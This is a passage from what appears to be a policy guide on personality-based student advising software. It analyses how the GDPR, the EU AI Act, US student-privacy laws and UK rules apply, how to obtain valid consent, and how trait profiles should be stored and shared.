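The original proposal would have narrowed the definition of personal data and, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, weakened Article 22's prohibition. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that member states removed both changes from their draft, and a Council of the EU note from April 2026 confirms that the old definition of personal data would stay. The GDPR amendments were still only a proposal in late May, the date of the Council's third draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2026). A college should check the status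 of the amendments before it signs a multi-year contract.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates software according to its purpose. It bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses and leaves most other uses alone. It applies alongside the GDPR, so a system not covered by one may still be covered by the other.

The adviser first has to check whether the software counts as AI under the EU AI Act. The Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs, which includes any chatbot. It probably doesn't cover a spreadsheet that adds up 12 answers and compares the total with a cutoff that a person chose. Scoring students' personalities this way is still profiling under the GDPR.

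A trial may be exempt from the AI Act, which excludes systems that exist only for scientific research. The exclusion appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. A university that builds a trait-based tool solely for an experiment with volunteers can probably rely on it. A vendor that tests a product on real students before selling it can't, and the separate exclusion for testing before launch doesn't cover tests in real conditions.

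#### The education list

High-risk uses of software appear in a list called Annex III. Its education section has four entries:

- deciding on admission, or assigning people to institutions and programmes;
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning;
- assessing the level of education that someone will receive or can access;
- detecting cheating in tests.

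If "steer" has its ordinary meaning, the entry on learning outcomes could cover much advising software, because such software uses last term's grades to suggest next term's courses. In its draft, the European Commission reads the entry more narrowly, as covering only evaluations that count towards a final grade, a qualification or academic standing. This excludes adaptive tutors and learning analytics that support students as they learn. An assistant that gives students feedback is covered if teachers also use its reports to set grades.

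For advising, the entries on assignment and level matter more. The draft extends assignment to specific courses within an institution, so software that helps decide whether Owen may take organic chemistry is probably on the list. The entry on level covers software that indicates to staff whether a student should be in a beginner, intermediate or advanced class. It also covers a classifier that places pupils in special education using psychological evaluations, including reports on their emotional intelligence. This is the draft's closest example to a trait profile.

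Other advising tools are not on the list because they inform the student's own choice. The draft's examples are a platform that suggests degree programmes to school pupils based on their stated preferences, a university chatbot that explains admission requirements, and a tool that recommends courses to students based on the interests and goals they describe. The draft stresses that this last tool is not for use by an institution.

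A trait-based recommendation to Owen doesn't fit either group neatly, because the college provides the software and a trait score is not a preference he has stated. If only he sees the recommendation and he can sign up for five courses regardless, it is probably off the list. If his adviser also sees it when she decides whether to approve the fifth course, it is probably on the list. Trait-based reminders and feedback are probably off the list, since they don't determine whether he gets a place on a course.

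One of the draft's examples is an unlisted "learning companion" that adapts to the learning styles of students with autism, dyslexia or ADHD. The idea of learning styles is discredited, but the classification doesn't depend on whether the adaptation works, so a college shouldn't take it as an endorsement.

#### Why profiling removes the exemption

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list from the high-risk rules if it does a narrow procedural task, polishes work a person has finished, looks for patterns in past decisions or prepares material for an assessment. For example, a program that sorts admission files by degree level is exempt even though it handles admissions.

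A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, according to the wording reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, so none of these exemptions applies to it. Trait-based software profiles students by evaluating personal aspects of them, so it is high-risk if its use is on the list.

The order of the questions matters because profiling doesn't put a system on the list. Software that uses Owen's conscientiousness score to time a reminder profiles him, but the high-risk rules don't apply if reminders aren't listed.

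Adding a human adviser doesn't change whether a use is listed, according to the European Commission's draft. Nor does splitting the software, because the Commission treats a program that scores personality and another that turns the score into a placement as one system. A college that adapts a general-purpose chatbot for a listed use takes on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for the developer, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. Even without buying anything, an adviser who asks an ordinary chatbot to place her students in courses may create a legal problem for her employer.

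The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) could still change. The consultation on them closed on 23 July 2026, according to the law firm Arendt. The part on general principles states that the guidelines won't be binding and that only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

#### What the Act bans

Some practices are illegal whatever safeguards a college adds. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, and the first eight have been illegal since February 2025. Four of them are relevant to advising.

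The ban on harmful manipulation covers techniques that are subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. It applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Sending a worried student a gentler reminder clearly falls outside the ban. A vendor that identifies students prone to worry and falsely warns them that they are at risk of failing, in order to sell them expensive tutoring, comes much closer to breaching it. Advice can also be manipulative without falling under the ban.

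A separate ban covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, not personality. Software that exploits a student's neuroticism would break this rule only if it also exploited a listed vulnerability, such as an anxiety disorder that counts as a disability. The ban on manipulation has no such limit, so it is more likely to prohibit the misuse of trait scores.

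The ban on social scoring covers scoring people over time on their behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personality characteristics, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. Using a score from advising chats to rank Owen's application for student housing could break this ban.

The fourth ban is on inferring emotions in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It doesn't clearly cover personality, for two reasons. An emotion is a state, whereas personality is a trait. The Act also defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data, which come from physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a voice. The sentence that sets out the ban doesn't mention biometrics, but in its 2025 guidelines on banned practices the Commission reads the ban as limited to biometric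 data. Under that reading, the ban could cover emotions inferred from the rhythm of Owen's typing, which can be biometric, but not from the wording of his messages.

A chatbot that estimates conscientiousness from typed messages therefore falls outside the ban. The ban does cover software that watches a student through a webcam for signs of stress, and it would still apply if the software read emotions from her face and called the result "emotional stability".

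#### Dates and duties

The AI Act's duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

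According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by December 2027 come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified, and many universities are public bodies. A college that buys trait-based software next year shouldn't rely on this exemption, since such software tends to change with every new model.

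The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data, write technical documentation, build in human oversight and register the system. From December 2027, a provider that claims an exemption will also have to document its reasoning and register the system. The college must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the software, keep its logs and tell students that it is using the system on them. Public bodies, and private bodies that provide public services, must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using the system. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for that assessment until 15 January 2027.

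The Act's duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026 (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

The amendment also allows providers and users of any AI system to process sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary. A college could use this provision to check whether its software treats disabled students worse, but not to build trait profiles.

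### United States

In Ohio, Owen's main protection would be the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), which covers schools and colleges that receive federal education funding. It dates from 1974 and has no rule on profiling, inference or automated decisions. Its main purposes are to let students see their records and to limit who the college can share them with.

FERPA applies to an inferred trait once the college stores it. The law defines education records as those that directly relate to a student and that the institution, or someone acting for it, maintains. The definition doesn't depend on where the information came from, so "low conscientiousness, estimated from chat history" is as much a record as a grade in statistics. The student can ask to see it, and the college generally needs the student's consent to disclose it, although an exception covers staff and contractors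 with a legitimate educational interest.

There is also an exception for private notes. If an adviser jots "cheerful, bit disorganised" on a pad that only she uses, the note isn't an education record, but typing the same words into advising software that her colleagues can open creates one.

Owen has only a limited right to correct the record. FERPA lets students ask the college to amend information that is inaccurate or misleading, but the Department of Education doesn't apply this to grades, opinions or substantive decisions. A model's guess about someone's personality could count as an inaccurate fact or as an opinion. If the college refuses, Owen can have a hearing and add a statement to the file. He can't sue under FERPA, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that the law gives individuals no such right.

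#### Younger students

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) protects children under 13, so it doesn't apply to Owen but can apply to a career website for middle-school pupils. Companies must get a parent's permission before they collect a child's personal information online. The Federal Trade Commission amended the rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply. The new version adds biometric identifiers to the definition of personal information, requires separate permission for most sharing with third parties, and forbids keeping children's data indefinitely.

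The Commission considered adding inferred data to COPPA's definition of personal information but decided against it, because the law covers information collected from a child. That includes a personality questionnaire attached to a child's account and the messages from which a chatbot might infer a personality, but it may not include the inference itself. A separate federal law restricts some school surveys on psychological matters.

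#### State laws

Several states restrict student profiles more than federal law does. California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act, which many other states have copied, applies to companies that run online services for schools. It bars them from using information their service has "created or gathered" to amass a profile of a pupil, except for school purposes. The word "created" appears to cover inferences. A counsellor's career questionnaire would normally count as a school purpose, but a profile built for advertisers would not. The Naviance litigation is an example of a dispute over sharing such data.

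Colorado's 2016 student data law explicitly includes data that a school or its contractor has "inferred" in its definition of student information. Contractors may create a personal profile only for purposes the school has authorised or with consent from the student or a parent.

These laws mainly protect school pupils, so they do little for Owen. California's general consumer privacy law counts inferences about someone's "psychological trends" and "aptitudes" as personal information, but it applies to larger businesses, not to public or non-profit colleges. It could cover a company that sells personality-based planning directly to students.

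### United Kingdom

In Leeds, Owen would have much the same basic rights as in Galway, because the UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The AI Act generally wouldn't apply unless the software's output were used in the EU.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on automated decisions. An organisation can now generally make a significant decision without meaningful human involvement if it tells the person, lets them comment on and contest the decision, and offers a human review. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. Whether neuroticism is health data therefore matters even more in the UK than in Ireland, because it determines whether the relaxed or the stricter rules apply.

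Owen is too old for the UK's children's code, but it would apply to a 16-year-old choosing a university. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, wrote the code for online services that under-18s are likely to use. These services should keep profiling off by default unless there is a compelling reason, in the child's best interests, to have it on, and they should protect the child from any harm from profiling. A child can switch on personality-based suggestions, but the service shouldn't nudge her to do so if it doesn't need the data.

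The code makes an exception for profiling that is essential to the service a child has asked for. This covers a website that offers only personality-based career suggestions, because it can't work without profiling. A degree-search website doesn't need profiling to work, so it should leave the personality feature off.

The code doesn't cover schools, and it normally doesn't cover a company that handles pupils' data only on a school's instructions. It can apply if the company also uses the data for its own purposes, such as developing products. A school that buys advising software should check the contract for such uses, since the company could otherwise use pupils' profiles for its own research.

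### Classifying common uses

| Use | Place | Likely classification | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing reminders by trait score | EU | Profiling; not on the AI Act's list | Have a legal basis, tell students, respect objections |
| Recommending a course load that only the student sees | EU | Profiling; probably not on the list | The same, and disclose that a chatbot is AI |
| Helping staff approve or refuse a course | EU | High-risk with no exemption; possibly an automated decision | Keep real human control; meet the high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |
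| Storing a neuroticism score | EU and UK | Possibly health data | Get explicit consent, or don't collect it |
| Reading stress from a face or voice | EU | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Don't use it |
| Refusing a course with no meaningful human involvement | UK | Automated decision, if significant | Explain it, allow a challenge, offer human review |
| Storing an inferred trait in a college file | US | Education record under FERPA | Let the student see it and limit disclosure |
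| Giving a personality quiz on a website for under-13s | US | Children's personal information under COPPA | Get a parent's permission and limit storage |
| Profiling pupils through a school's online service | California and similar states | Allowed only for school purposes | Don't build profiles for other uses |
| Personalising a consumer website for under-18s | UK | Profiling under the children's code | Keep it off by default |

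## Asking for consent

Several of these rules depend on consent, and Borchers and colleagues want students to opt in even where no law requires it.

Consent is valid if it is informed, specific, freely given and revocable. Suppose Owen's university sends this invented email to every student in the week before course registration:

> Help us get to know you! Please complete this short personality questionnaire before you register, so that we can improve your student experience. By continuing, you accept our privacy policy.

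A student has to click to continue, so the university may believe it has consent, but the email fails on all four counts.

### Informed

The email leaves out what Owen needs to know to make an informed choice: what the university will do with his answers, what its software could work out from them, how often the software will be wrong, and what happens if he refuses.

A longer privacy notice may not help much, because people are bad at guessing what software can infer about them. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 240 American adults. Each participant read four short texts, each with clues from which a language model could infer one of eight personal facts, such as age, occupation or place of birth. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each fact on a five-point scale. Two of the five ratings counted as spotting the inference, so random answers would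 be right 40% of the time, and participants were right 48% of the time. Only 8% spotted all four inferences, and 14% spotted none.

Participants had the most trouble recognizing that a model could infer occupation, and only 21% did. In one text, the writer mentions getting more respect for driving people around after turning 30, which was enough for a model to infer that the writer was a taxi driver. Daily chatbot users did no better than people who rarely used chatbots. Participants also often expected a model to infer facts that the text didn't reveal.

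Telling students to be careful what they type doesn't protect them much either. When Wang and colleagues told participants what had been inferred from a text and asked them to rewrite it to hide that fact, only 28% of the rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's.

The study covered demographic facts, not personality, and participants judged other people's invented comments. It is also easier to tell what a questionnaire measures than what a chat reveals, since an item like "tends to be lazy" is plainly about laziness. But participants knew they were looking for inferences, while a student asking an advising chatbot about prerequisites has no such warning and would probably notice even less.

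A good notice therefore describes what the software might conclude, as well as which data it collects. It should also be honest about errors, because some students will refuse out of an exaggerated idea of what the software can do. For a questionnaire about conscientiousness, it might read:

> We'd like to ask you 12 questions about how you organise your work. If you answer, our software will use your score to suggest when to start planning and how to spread out your assignments. It may classify you as someone who tends to put things off, and that may be wrong. About one student in six would get different suggestions if they answered again on another day. No trial has shown that these suggestions improve grades. If you'd rather not answer, you can choose the same planning tools yourself.

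The one-in-six figure assumes a reliability of 0.85 and the cutoff in the workload example. The university can check the notice by asking twenty students to read it and then explain in their own words what will happen if they agree and if they refuse. If several get it wrong, the notice needs rewriting.

### Specific

Specific consent covers a stated purpose, and a new purpose needs a new request. "Improve your student experience" is too vague because it could cover almost anything, including ranking applications for student housing. The GDPR also requires an organisation to keep a request for consent distinct from other matters, so a line in the privacy policy isn't enough.

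The purpose stated in a consent request is specific enough if a stranger could tell whether a proposed use falls within it. "To time planning reminders this academic year" meets this test, because students who agree to it clearly haven't agreed to let the retention office use their personality scores to predict who will drop out, or to let the vendor use them to improve its product.

### Freely given

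The email asks students to complete the questionnaire "before you register", which suggests that they can't register without it. Removing those words would help, but the university would still have more power than Owen. It marks his exams, decides whether he can take a fifth course and writes his references, and he can't easily change universities halfway through a degree. He may agree for fear of looking uncooperative, even if nobody would hold a refusal against him.

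The GDPR's preamble warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance between the two sides, particularly when a public authority is asking, and many universities are public bodies. In 2019 the Swedish data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor after one of its schools used facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils. The school had asked for consent, but the authority ruled the consent invalid because the pupils depended on the school.

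Consent given to a public body can be valid. In their guidelines, European data protection authorities accept that a public school can ask pupils for permission to print their photographs in a magazine, provided that pupils who refuse are not disadvantaged. A voluntary questionnaire could meet the same standard if students lose nothing by ignoring it.

#### Legal grounds other than consent

A public university in the EU will more often rely on its public task, the work the law assigns it. It must then show that using the data is necessary for that work, which is hard to do for personality scores. If Owen's adviser can give the same advice based on his grades and working hours, she doesn't need his score. A private college may be able to rely on its legitimate interests, after weighing them against the student's. On either ground, the institution must stop if Owen objects, unless it can show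 compelling reasons to continue.

Neither ground is enough on its own for health data, so a public university that wants neuroticism scores may need explicit consent, and its position makes that consent hard to obtain.

A university can rely on its public task and still ask permission out of courtesy, but it then has to respect a refusal. Asking students for consent and then processing their data on another legal ground when they refuse would be misleading, and the European guidelines don't allow it.

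#### Reducing the pressure

The university can make refusing easier:

- Someone with no say over the student's marks or courses should send the request.
- Students should get at least a week to decide, outside registration and exam periods, and no more than one reminder.
- Advisers shouldn't be able to see who refused.
- Any reward should be too small to matter to a degree. A coffee voucher is fine, but priority registration isn't.

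To see how much pressure remains, the university could send the request in advisers' names to a random half of students and in a neutral office's name to the rest. If 80% agree when the request comes from advisers and 45% when it comes from the office, pressure probably explains some of the gap, although students may also trust their advisers more or read their advisers' emails more often.

### An equal service for students who refuse

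Students can refuse freely only if they will still get good advice. But the university has a reason to ask for their consent only if trait-based advice works better, and in that case students who refuse lose something.

The solution is to offer every student the same options and use the score to suggest a starting point. For example, students might choose between one reminder and three, a plain timetable and a week-by-week schedule, and four courses and five. If a student agrees, the software uses the score to suggest a combination. A student who refuses sees the same options, with a short description of whom each one tends to suit, and picks for himself. Owen can have the week-by-week schedule without answering a question about whether he is lazy. He may choose badly, but a suggestion based on a score with a wide margin of error can also be a bad one.

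Human advisers also have to give students with and without profiles equal service. If students with profiles get longer appointments, or their messages go to the top of the adviser's list, the others get worse service for keeping their privacy. The university can check this each term by comparing the two groups' waiting times, minutes with an adviser and replies to messages.

### Revocable

Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. If a student agreed with one click, the university can't make them book an appointment to withdraw. Withdrawal doesn't make the earlier use of the student's data unlawful, but the university has to stop using it.

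When a student withdraws consent, the software should also stop estimating their personality from other data. Suppose Owen agrees in October and withdraws in November. The university deletes his 12 answers, but the software still uses his late enrolment to estimate that he is disorganised and sends him the same advice as before. That advice would now be based on a poor measure of his conscientiousness instead of a fairly accurate one, and he wouldn't know it.

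Withdrawal therefore has to stop everything that depends on the trait:

- new estimates from enrolment records, platform data or chats;
- notes about his personality in the chatbot's memory;
- use of the old score in any later recommendation;
- labels that the software derived from the score, such as "needs structure".

Derived labels are the easiest to miss because they may be in a different database and no longer look like personality data. Deleting the stored copies is a separate task.

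Staff can test withdrawal with two dummy accounts that have identical courses, grades and enrolment dates. On one account, they consent to personality-based tailoring, record a low conscientiousness score, receive tailored advice for a few weeks and then withdraw consent. On the other, they never consent. If the two accounts still get different advice a week later, the withdrawal has not removed all the effects of the personality data. If the advice comes from a chatbot, the test needs many repetitions because the chatbot's answers vary.

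### Opt-in or opt-out

An opt-in system leaves out students who do nothing, while an opt-out system includes them. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count as consent under the GDPR, so a European university that includes students by default has to rely on another legal ground and let them object.

The best argument for opt-out is that opt-in leaves out the students who most need help. If a tool for disorganised students starts with an optional form, mostly organised students will sign up. A student who works nights, is struggling with a course and ignores the university's emails won't opt in, but may be the person the tool's reminders were meant for.

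But if disorganised students don't get round to opting in, they won't get round to opting out either. Under an opt-out system, the university would then have profiles of them because they hadn't read an email, which is weak evidence that they agree. Opt-out is easier to defend when the data are ordinary and the benefit is well established, such as a warning to anyone who has missed two assignments. Trait profiles are sensitive and nobody has shown that they improve advice, so students should have to opt in.

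Some of the gap between opt-in and opt-out consent rates probably comes from people not answering. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people in an online experiment whether they would be organ donors. When they had to opt in, 42% agreed, and when they had to opt out, 82% stayed in. When they had to choose with neither answer preselected, 79% agreed. People may feel quite differently about personality data, but a university can also leave both answers unselected. It can show each student a yes and a no of equal size, let them skip the question, and treat a skipped question as a no.

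#### How uneven opt-in distorts the results

In *Disparities in Students' Propensity to Consent to Learning Analytics*, Li, Sun, Schaub and Brooks (2022) found that some students are more willing than others to agree to the use of their data. If the students who agree differ from the rest in the trait that the system measures, its results may be wrong for those who don't.

Suppose a university has 10,000 students, and 60% of the more conscientious half opt in but only 30% of the less conscientious half do. Suppose also that, as in the earlier invented example, a planning reminder raises grades by 0.10 of a grade point on average, and the gain shrinks by 0.08 for each additional standard deviation of conscientiousness.

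| | All students | Students who opt in |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 10,000 | 4,500 |
| Share from the less conscientious half | 50% | 33% |
| Average conscientiousness, in standard deviations | 0 | +0.27 |
| Average gain from the reminder, in grade points | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The university would underestimate the reminder by about a fifth, and would reach only 30% of the students who gain most from it.

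A bigger problem arises if the university scores students against only those who opted in. A student who is exactly average for the university would then appear to be 0.28 standard deviations below average. If the university applied a rule to all students that was meant to flag those more than a third of a standard deviation below average, it would flag 48% of them instead of about 37%.

Opt-in bias distorts correlations less. Suppose 60% of students who are above average on grades and conscientiousness combined opt in, and 30% of the rest do. A true correlation of 0.27 between grades and conscientiousness would then appear as about 0.24. A study of volunteers can therefore be a decent guide to whether a trait is related to grades, even if it gives a poor estimate of how many students need help. This applies to the workload study by Borchers and Pardos.

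The university can correct part of the bias by giving more weight to consenting students from groups that rarely agree. If a quarter of part-time students opt in, each one can count as four. But it can't weight by conscientiousness, because it doesn't have scores for the students who refused, and collecting them would defeat the purpose of asking. It can at least publish the consent rate for each department, year and level of past grades, so that readers know which groups are underrepresented.

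### Five separate permissions

A single "I agree" covers several things that a student might want to decide separately. Owen may be curious about his personality but not want it to affect his advice, or be happy to help researchers but not want his adviser to see the score. The university should ask for five permissions:

| Permission | What the student allows | What a refusal means |
|---|---|---|
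| Measuring | The university scores a questionnaire and shows the student the result | Nobody asks again that year |
| Inferring | Software estimates traits from enrolment records, platform data or chats | The software can still react to a missed deadline, but not draw conclusions about personality |
| Tailoring | The score changes the timing, wording or content of advice | The student keeps the result and uses the ordinary menu |
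| Research | Named researchers analyse the score together with grades | The advice stays the same |
| Sharing | A named person or organisation sees the score | The score stays inside the advising software |

Illinois makes a similar distinction for mental health screening in schools. The state's guidance treats permission for a pupil to take part as legally distinct from consent to use, store, disclose or act on the results, according to the law firm Franczek's summary, *ISBE and U.S. Department of Education Guidance on Student Mental Health Screenings* (2026).

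Students asked for all five at once would probably click through them with little thought. It is better to ask for each when it becomes relevant. Owen first decides whether to answer the questionnaire. After seeing his score, he decides whether the software may use it. He can make a more informed choice then than beforehand, because he knows what the software would conclude. The research request can come later in the term. The university should ask about sharing only when there is a specific recipient, and it should name them.

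If a student declines to answer the personality questionnaire, developers must not infer his traits from his behaviour instead. They might see this as a way to fill in missing answers, but an estimate from his chat history would overrule his decision.

The university should record the exact wording each student agreed to and the date. It should also ask again every year, because a trait score shouldn't guide advice for longer than that.

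### School pupils and their parents

In American schools, parents often have to decide. The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA) is a federal law that requires a parent's written consent before a school requires a pupil under 18 to take a survey, evaluation or analysis on certain topics. EducationCounsel (2026), a law and policy firm, lists eight:

- political beliefs or affiliations of the pupil or parents;
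- mental or psychological problems of the pupil or family;
- sexual behaviour or attitudes;
- illegal, antisocial, self-incriminating or demeaning behaviour;
- critical judgements of close family members;
- legally privileged relationships, such as those with lawyers, doctors and ministers;
- religious practices or beliefs of the pupil or parents;
- income, except where the law requires it to decide who qualifies for a programme.

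Schools used to have a lot of freedom to avoid the word "required" by calling a survey optional. The US Education Department removed most of that freedom in its annual letter to school officials on 26 August 2026. It now treats any survey on these topics that school staff give to pupils as required, whatever the school calls it. Parents must be able to review the questions and must agree in writing, and K-12 Dive reports that letting them opt out isn't enough. The department also applies the rule whether or not federal money pays for the survey, although the usual reading, EducationCounsel notes, covered only activities the department funded.

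In *USED Releases Guidance on Ed Tech in Schools and Annual Update*, Ellerson Ng (2026) calls the move to written consent a notable change. A month earlier, the U.S. Department of Education (2026) had described the law as giving parents "notice and opt-out rights".

The letter is the department's interpretation, and a court could reject it. EducationCounsel expects a Justice Department lawsuit against the public schools of Kansas City, Kansas, to test parts of it. In early December the Justice Department's lawyers backed the demand for parents' permission in a nonbinding opinion (Lumpkin, 2026, *Justice Department says schools must share gender identity records with parents*). Schools still have a financial reason to comply now, because in October the government threatened to withhold federal funds over mental health screenings (Modan, 2026, *Trump administration threatens federal funds over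 mental health screenings*).

#### Whether a personality questionnaire is covered

A neuroticism scale plausibly falls under "mental or psychological problems". The department counts questions about anxiety, depression and emotional wellbeing as covered, according to Franczek, and a neuroticism scale asks about much the same things. A school would take a considerable risk by arguing that a tendency to worry is part of normal personality and not a problem, because the department's description of covered questions extends to "other indicators of psychological or mental states".

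Conscientiousness alone is much less likely to be covered. It is less clear whether extraversion is covered, because the department also mentions questions about social interactions. A school that uses the full 60-item BFI-2 should get written consent for all of it, since the neuroticism questions are mixed in with the rest.

The law applies to an "analysis" as well as a survey, so a school could also need a parent's written consent before a chatbot estimates how anxious a pupil is from her messages. No court appears to have decided this, but the department reads the law broadly. It argues that questions in schools' support plans for transgender pupils may require parental consent (Gibbs, 2026, *School Districts in Five States Face Probes Into Hiding Gender Information*). It has also opened an investigation of three California districts over classroom materials that it calls "invasive questionnaires"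 (Modan, 2026, *3 California districts under federal probe for ethnic studies materials*).

Parents must be able to read the questions, which can be difficult with a commercial test. A Kentucky school let a mother see a mental health survey but refused to copy it because of copyright, and K-12 Dive reports that the courts sided with the district. Before buying a test, a school should check that the licence lets parents inspect it.

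The Bruman Group's *The Federal Update* (2026) explains that the rule concerns elementary and secondary pupils, so it doesn't apply to Owen's university, but the reasoning behind it fits his case rather well. Deseret News (2026) quotes the letter's list of pressures on a pupil, including "a desire to please a favored teacher" and fear of repercussions for not taking part. A first-year student who has just turned 18 has the same reasons to say yes, and no parent has to consent for her.

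#### When parent and pupil disagree

A parent's signature removes some of the pressure, because the teacher doesn't mark the parent's work. But the pupil has to answer the questions and live with the advice, so the school should ask her as well. Researchers who study children usually do this and call the child's agreement assent. Both the parent and the pupil should have to agree to a trait profile, and either should be able to stop it. A pupil whose parents refuse can still use the ordinary planning tools.

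A school can't promise a pupil that her parents won't see her answers, because FERPA normally lets them inspect her records, including a stored neuroticism score, until she turns 18. American schools and states are also fighting over whether schools may keep a pupil's gender identity from parents. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that some states, including Iowa and Indiana, require schools to tell parents when a pupil asks to change pronouns, while many schools elsewhere forbid staff to tell them without the pupil's consent. In March the Supreme Court sided with parents who had challenged California's policies. However that dispute ends, a pupil should know who can read her answers about low mood before she gives them. If knowing this makes her unwilling to answer honestly, the school shouldn't ask.

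State law can also differ from federal law. From the 2027–28 school year, Illinois schools are due to offer pupils in grades 3 to 12 a mental health screening at least once a year, and families can opt out. America First Legal, a conservative legal group, objects in its *Illinois Mental Health Screening Law Letter* (2025) that the PPRA requires written consent. A school that followed only the state's opt-out procedure would not comply with the PPRA as the Education Department reads it.

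In the EU, children can consent to an online service's use of their personal data from the age of 16, or from a lower age set by their country, but no lower than 13. Ireland kept 16, and the UK chose 13. These ages apply only when a service is offered directly to the child and relies on consent. When a school runs the questionnaire itself, they don't determine who decides.

In the United States, students gain control of their education records when they turn 18 or start college, whichever comes first. A 17-year-old first-year student therefore decides for herself whether to consent, and her university shouldn't rely on a form her parents signed when she was in high school.

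## Storing, sharing and deleting trait profiles

Once students have agreed to answer the questionnaire, the college has to decide where to store their scores, who can see them and when to delete them. Two events in 2026 show what can go wrong: a legal settlement over Naviance, a college-planning platform, and a theft of messages from Canvas, an online course platform. Neither is known to have involved trait scores, but scores could leak in the same ways.

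### Why a trait profile is riskier than a grade

A leaked trait profile is harder to remedy than a leaked password or grade. A student can change the password. A poor grade describes only one course, which the student can retake, and an employer will probably care more about the final result than a bad mark from second year. Personality scores drift, but someone who copied a student's profile at twenty would still know something about them at twenty-seven.

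The profile may also be wrong, and a stranger couldn't tell. The college knows that Owen's score has a wide margin of error and that he answered the questions on a single day, but a stolen spreadsheet would contain only his name and "2.67".

Employers could misuse even an accurate score. Owen answered his university candidly and scored 0.8 standard deviations below average on conscientiousness, lower than about 79% of people. Job applicants tend to score themselves about 0.45 standard deviations higher than non-applicants do, so an employer who compared Owen with applicants would place him 1.25 below their average, lower than about 89% of them.

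An insurer selling long-term illness cover might want a student's neuroticism score, and so might a company advertising expensive loans to worried people. A fraudster could use the score to choose which students to send frightening fake emails about unpaid fees.

### Which transfers are acceptable

In *Privacy in Context* (2010), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that such transfers should be judged by the norms of the setting in which someone gave the information, an idea she calls contextual integrity. Patients expect their doctor to discuss their symptoms with a specialist but not with their landlord. Judging a transfer involves asking whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared, such as in confidence or for sale. A transfer that breaks the setting's norms is suspect, but it can still be justified if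 it serves the setting's purposes better than the old practice did.

Suppose Owen's adviser tells his chemistry lecturer, who marks his work, that Owen scored low on conscientiousness. Owen answered the questionnaire so that software could time his reminders. FERPA may permit the disclosure, but it still breaks the norm under which he gave his answers. It also has little educational value, since the lecturer can already see whether his lab reports arrive on time.

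Passing the score to a software vendor is easier to justify, provided the vendor uses it only on the university's instructions, because the vendor is then doing little more than storing it for the university. If the same vendor uses the scores to develop a product for other colleges, Owen never agreed to that use.

When a vendor shares trait profiles with an advertiser, both the recipient and the purpose change. The Parent Coalition for Student Privacy's *PowerSchool/Naviance court settlement* (2026) cites reports by the news site The Markup that colleges could send targeted advertisements through Naviance, in some cases based on race. According to the group, the advertisements looked like objective recommendations. Students who trust their school's platform could easily mistake such advertisements for impartial advice.

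The hardest case is a school that shows a pupil's trait score to a parent. Pupils know that parents see report cards, but a pupil may answer questions about low mood as she would in a counsellor's office, where she expects more privacy. The law usually favours the parent until the pupil turns 18. Even then, FERPA allows, but doesn't require, an American college to share records with parents who claim the student as a dependent for tax purposes. A college that holds trait scores should have a policy of refusing to share them with parents.

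Nissenbaum's test works best where norms are well established, and trait-based advising is too new to have any. The closest comparison is probably what a student tells an adviser in private. Existing norms can also be bad. A retention office that used trait scores to find struggling students would break the terms under which it received the scores, but it might help some of those students, and it could ask students for permission first.

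#### Function creep

Function creep is the gradual expansion of data use beyond its original purpose. A college might collect conscientiousness scores to time reminders. A year later, the retention office asks for them to forecast who will drop out, and then the housing office wants them to decide who gets a room on a quiet floor. Each request seems reasonable and takes little effort to grant because the scores already exist.

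One person at the college should have the job of refusing new uses of trait profiles until students have agreed to them. That person can keep a list of every program and office that reads the profiles, and compare it each term with the consent wording students accepted. If the list has grown but the wording hasn't changed, the college may be using profiles in ways students haven't agreed to.

### The Naviance case

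Hobsons developed Naviance, and PowerSchool, a large seller of school software, acquired it in 2021. In August 2023 a Chicago student known in court as Q.J. sued both companies, the city's school board and Heap, an analytics company.

According to the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, the lawsuit alleged that tracking technology in Naviance sent information to Google, Microsoft and Heap. The group lists names, ID numbers, photographs, demographic details, survey responses and private messages with teachers among that information. The survey responses could include answers to personality questionnaires, but the group doesn't specify which surveys were involved. The PowerSchool Naviance Settlement website refers only to "confidential and sensitive communications", so the case is not evidence that anyone's personality answers reached an advertiser.

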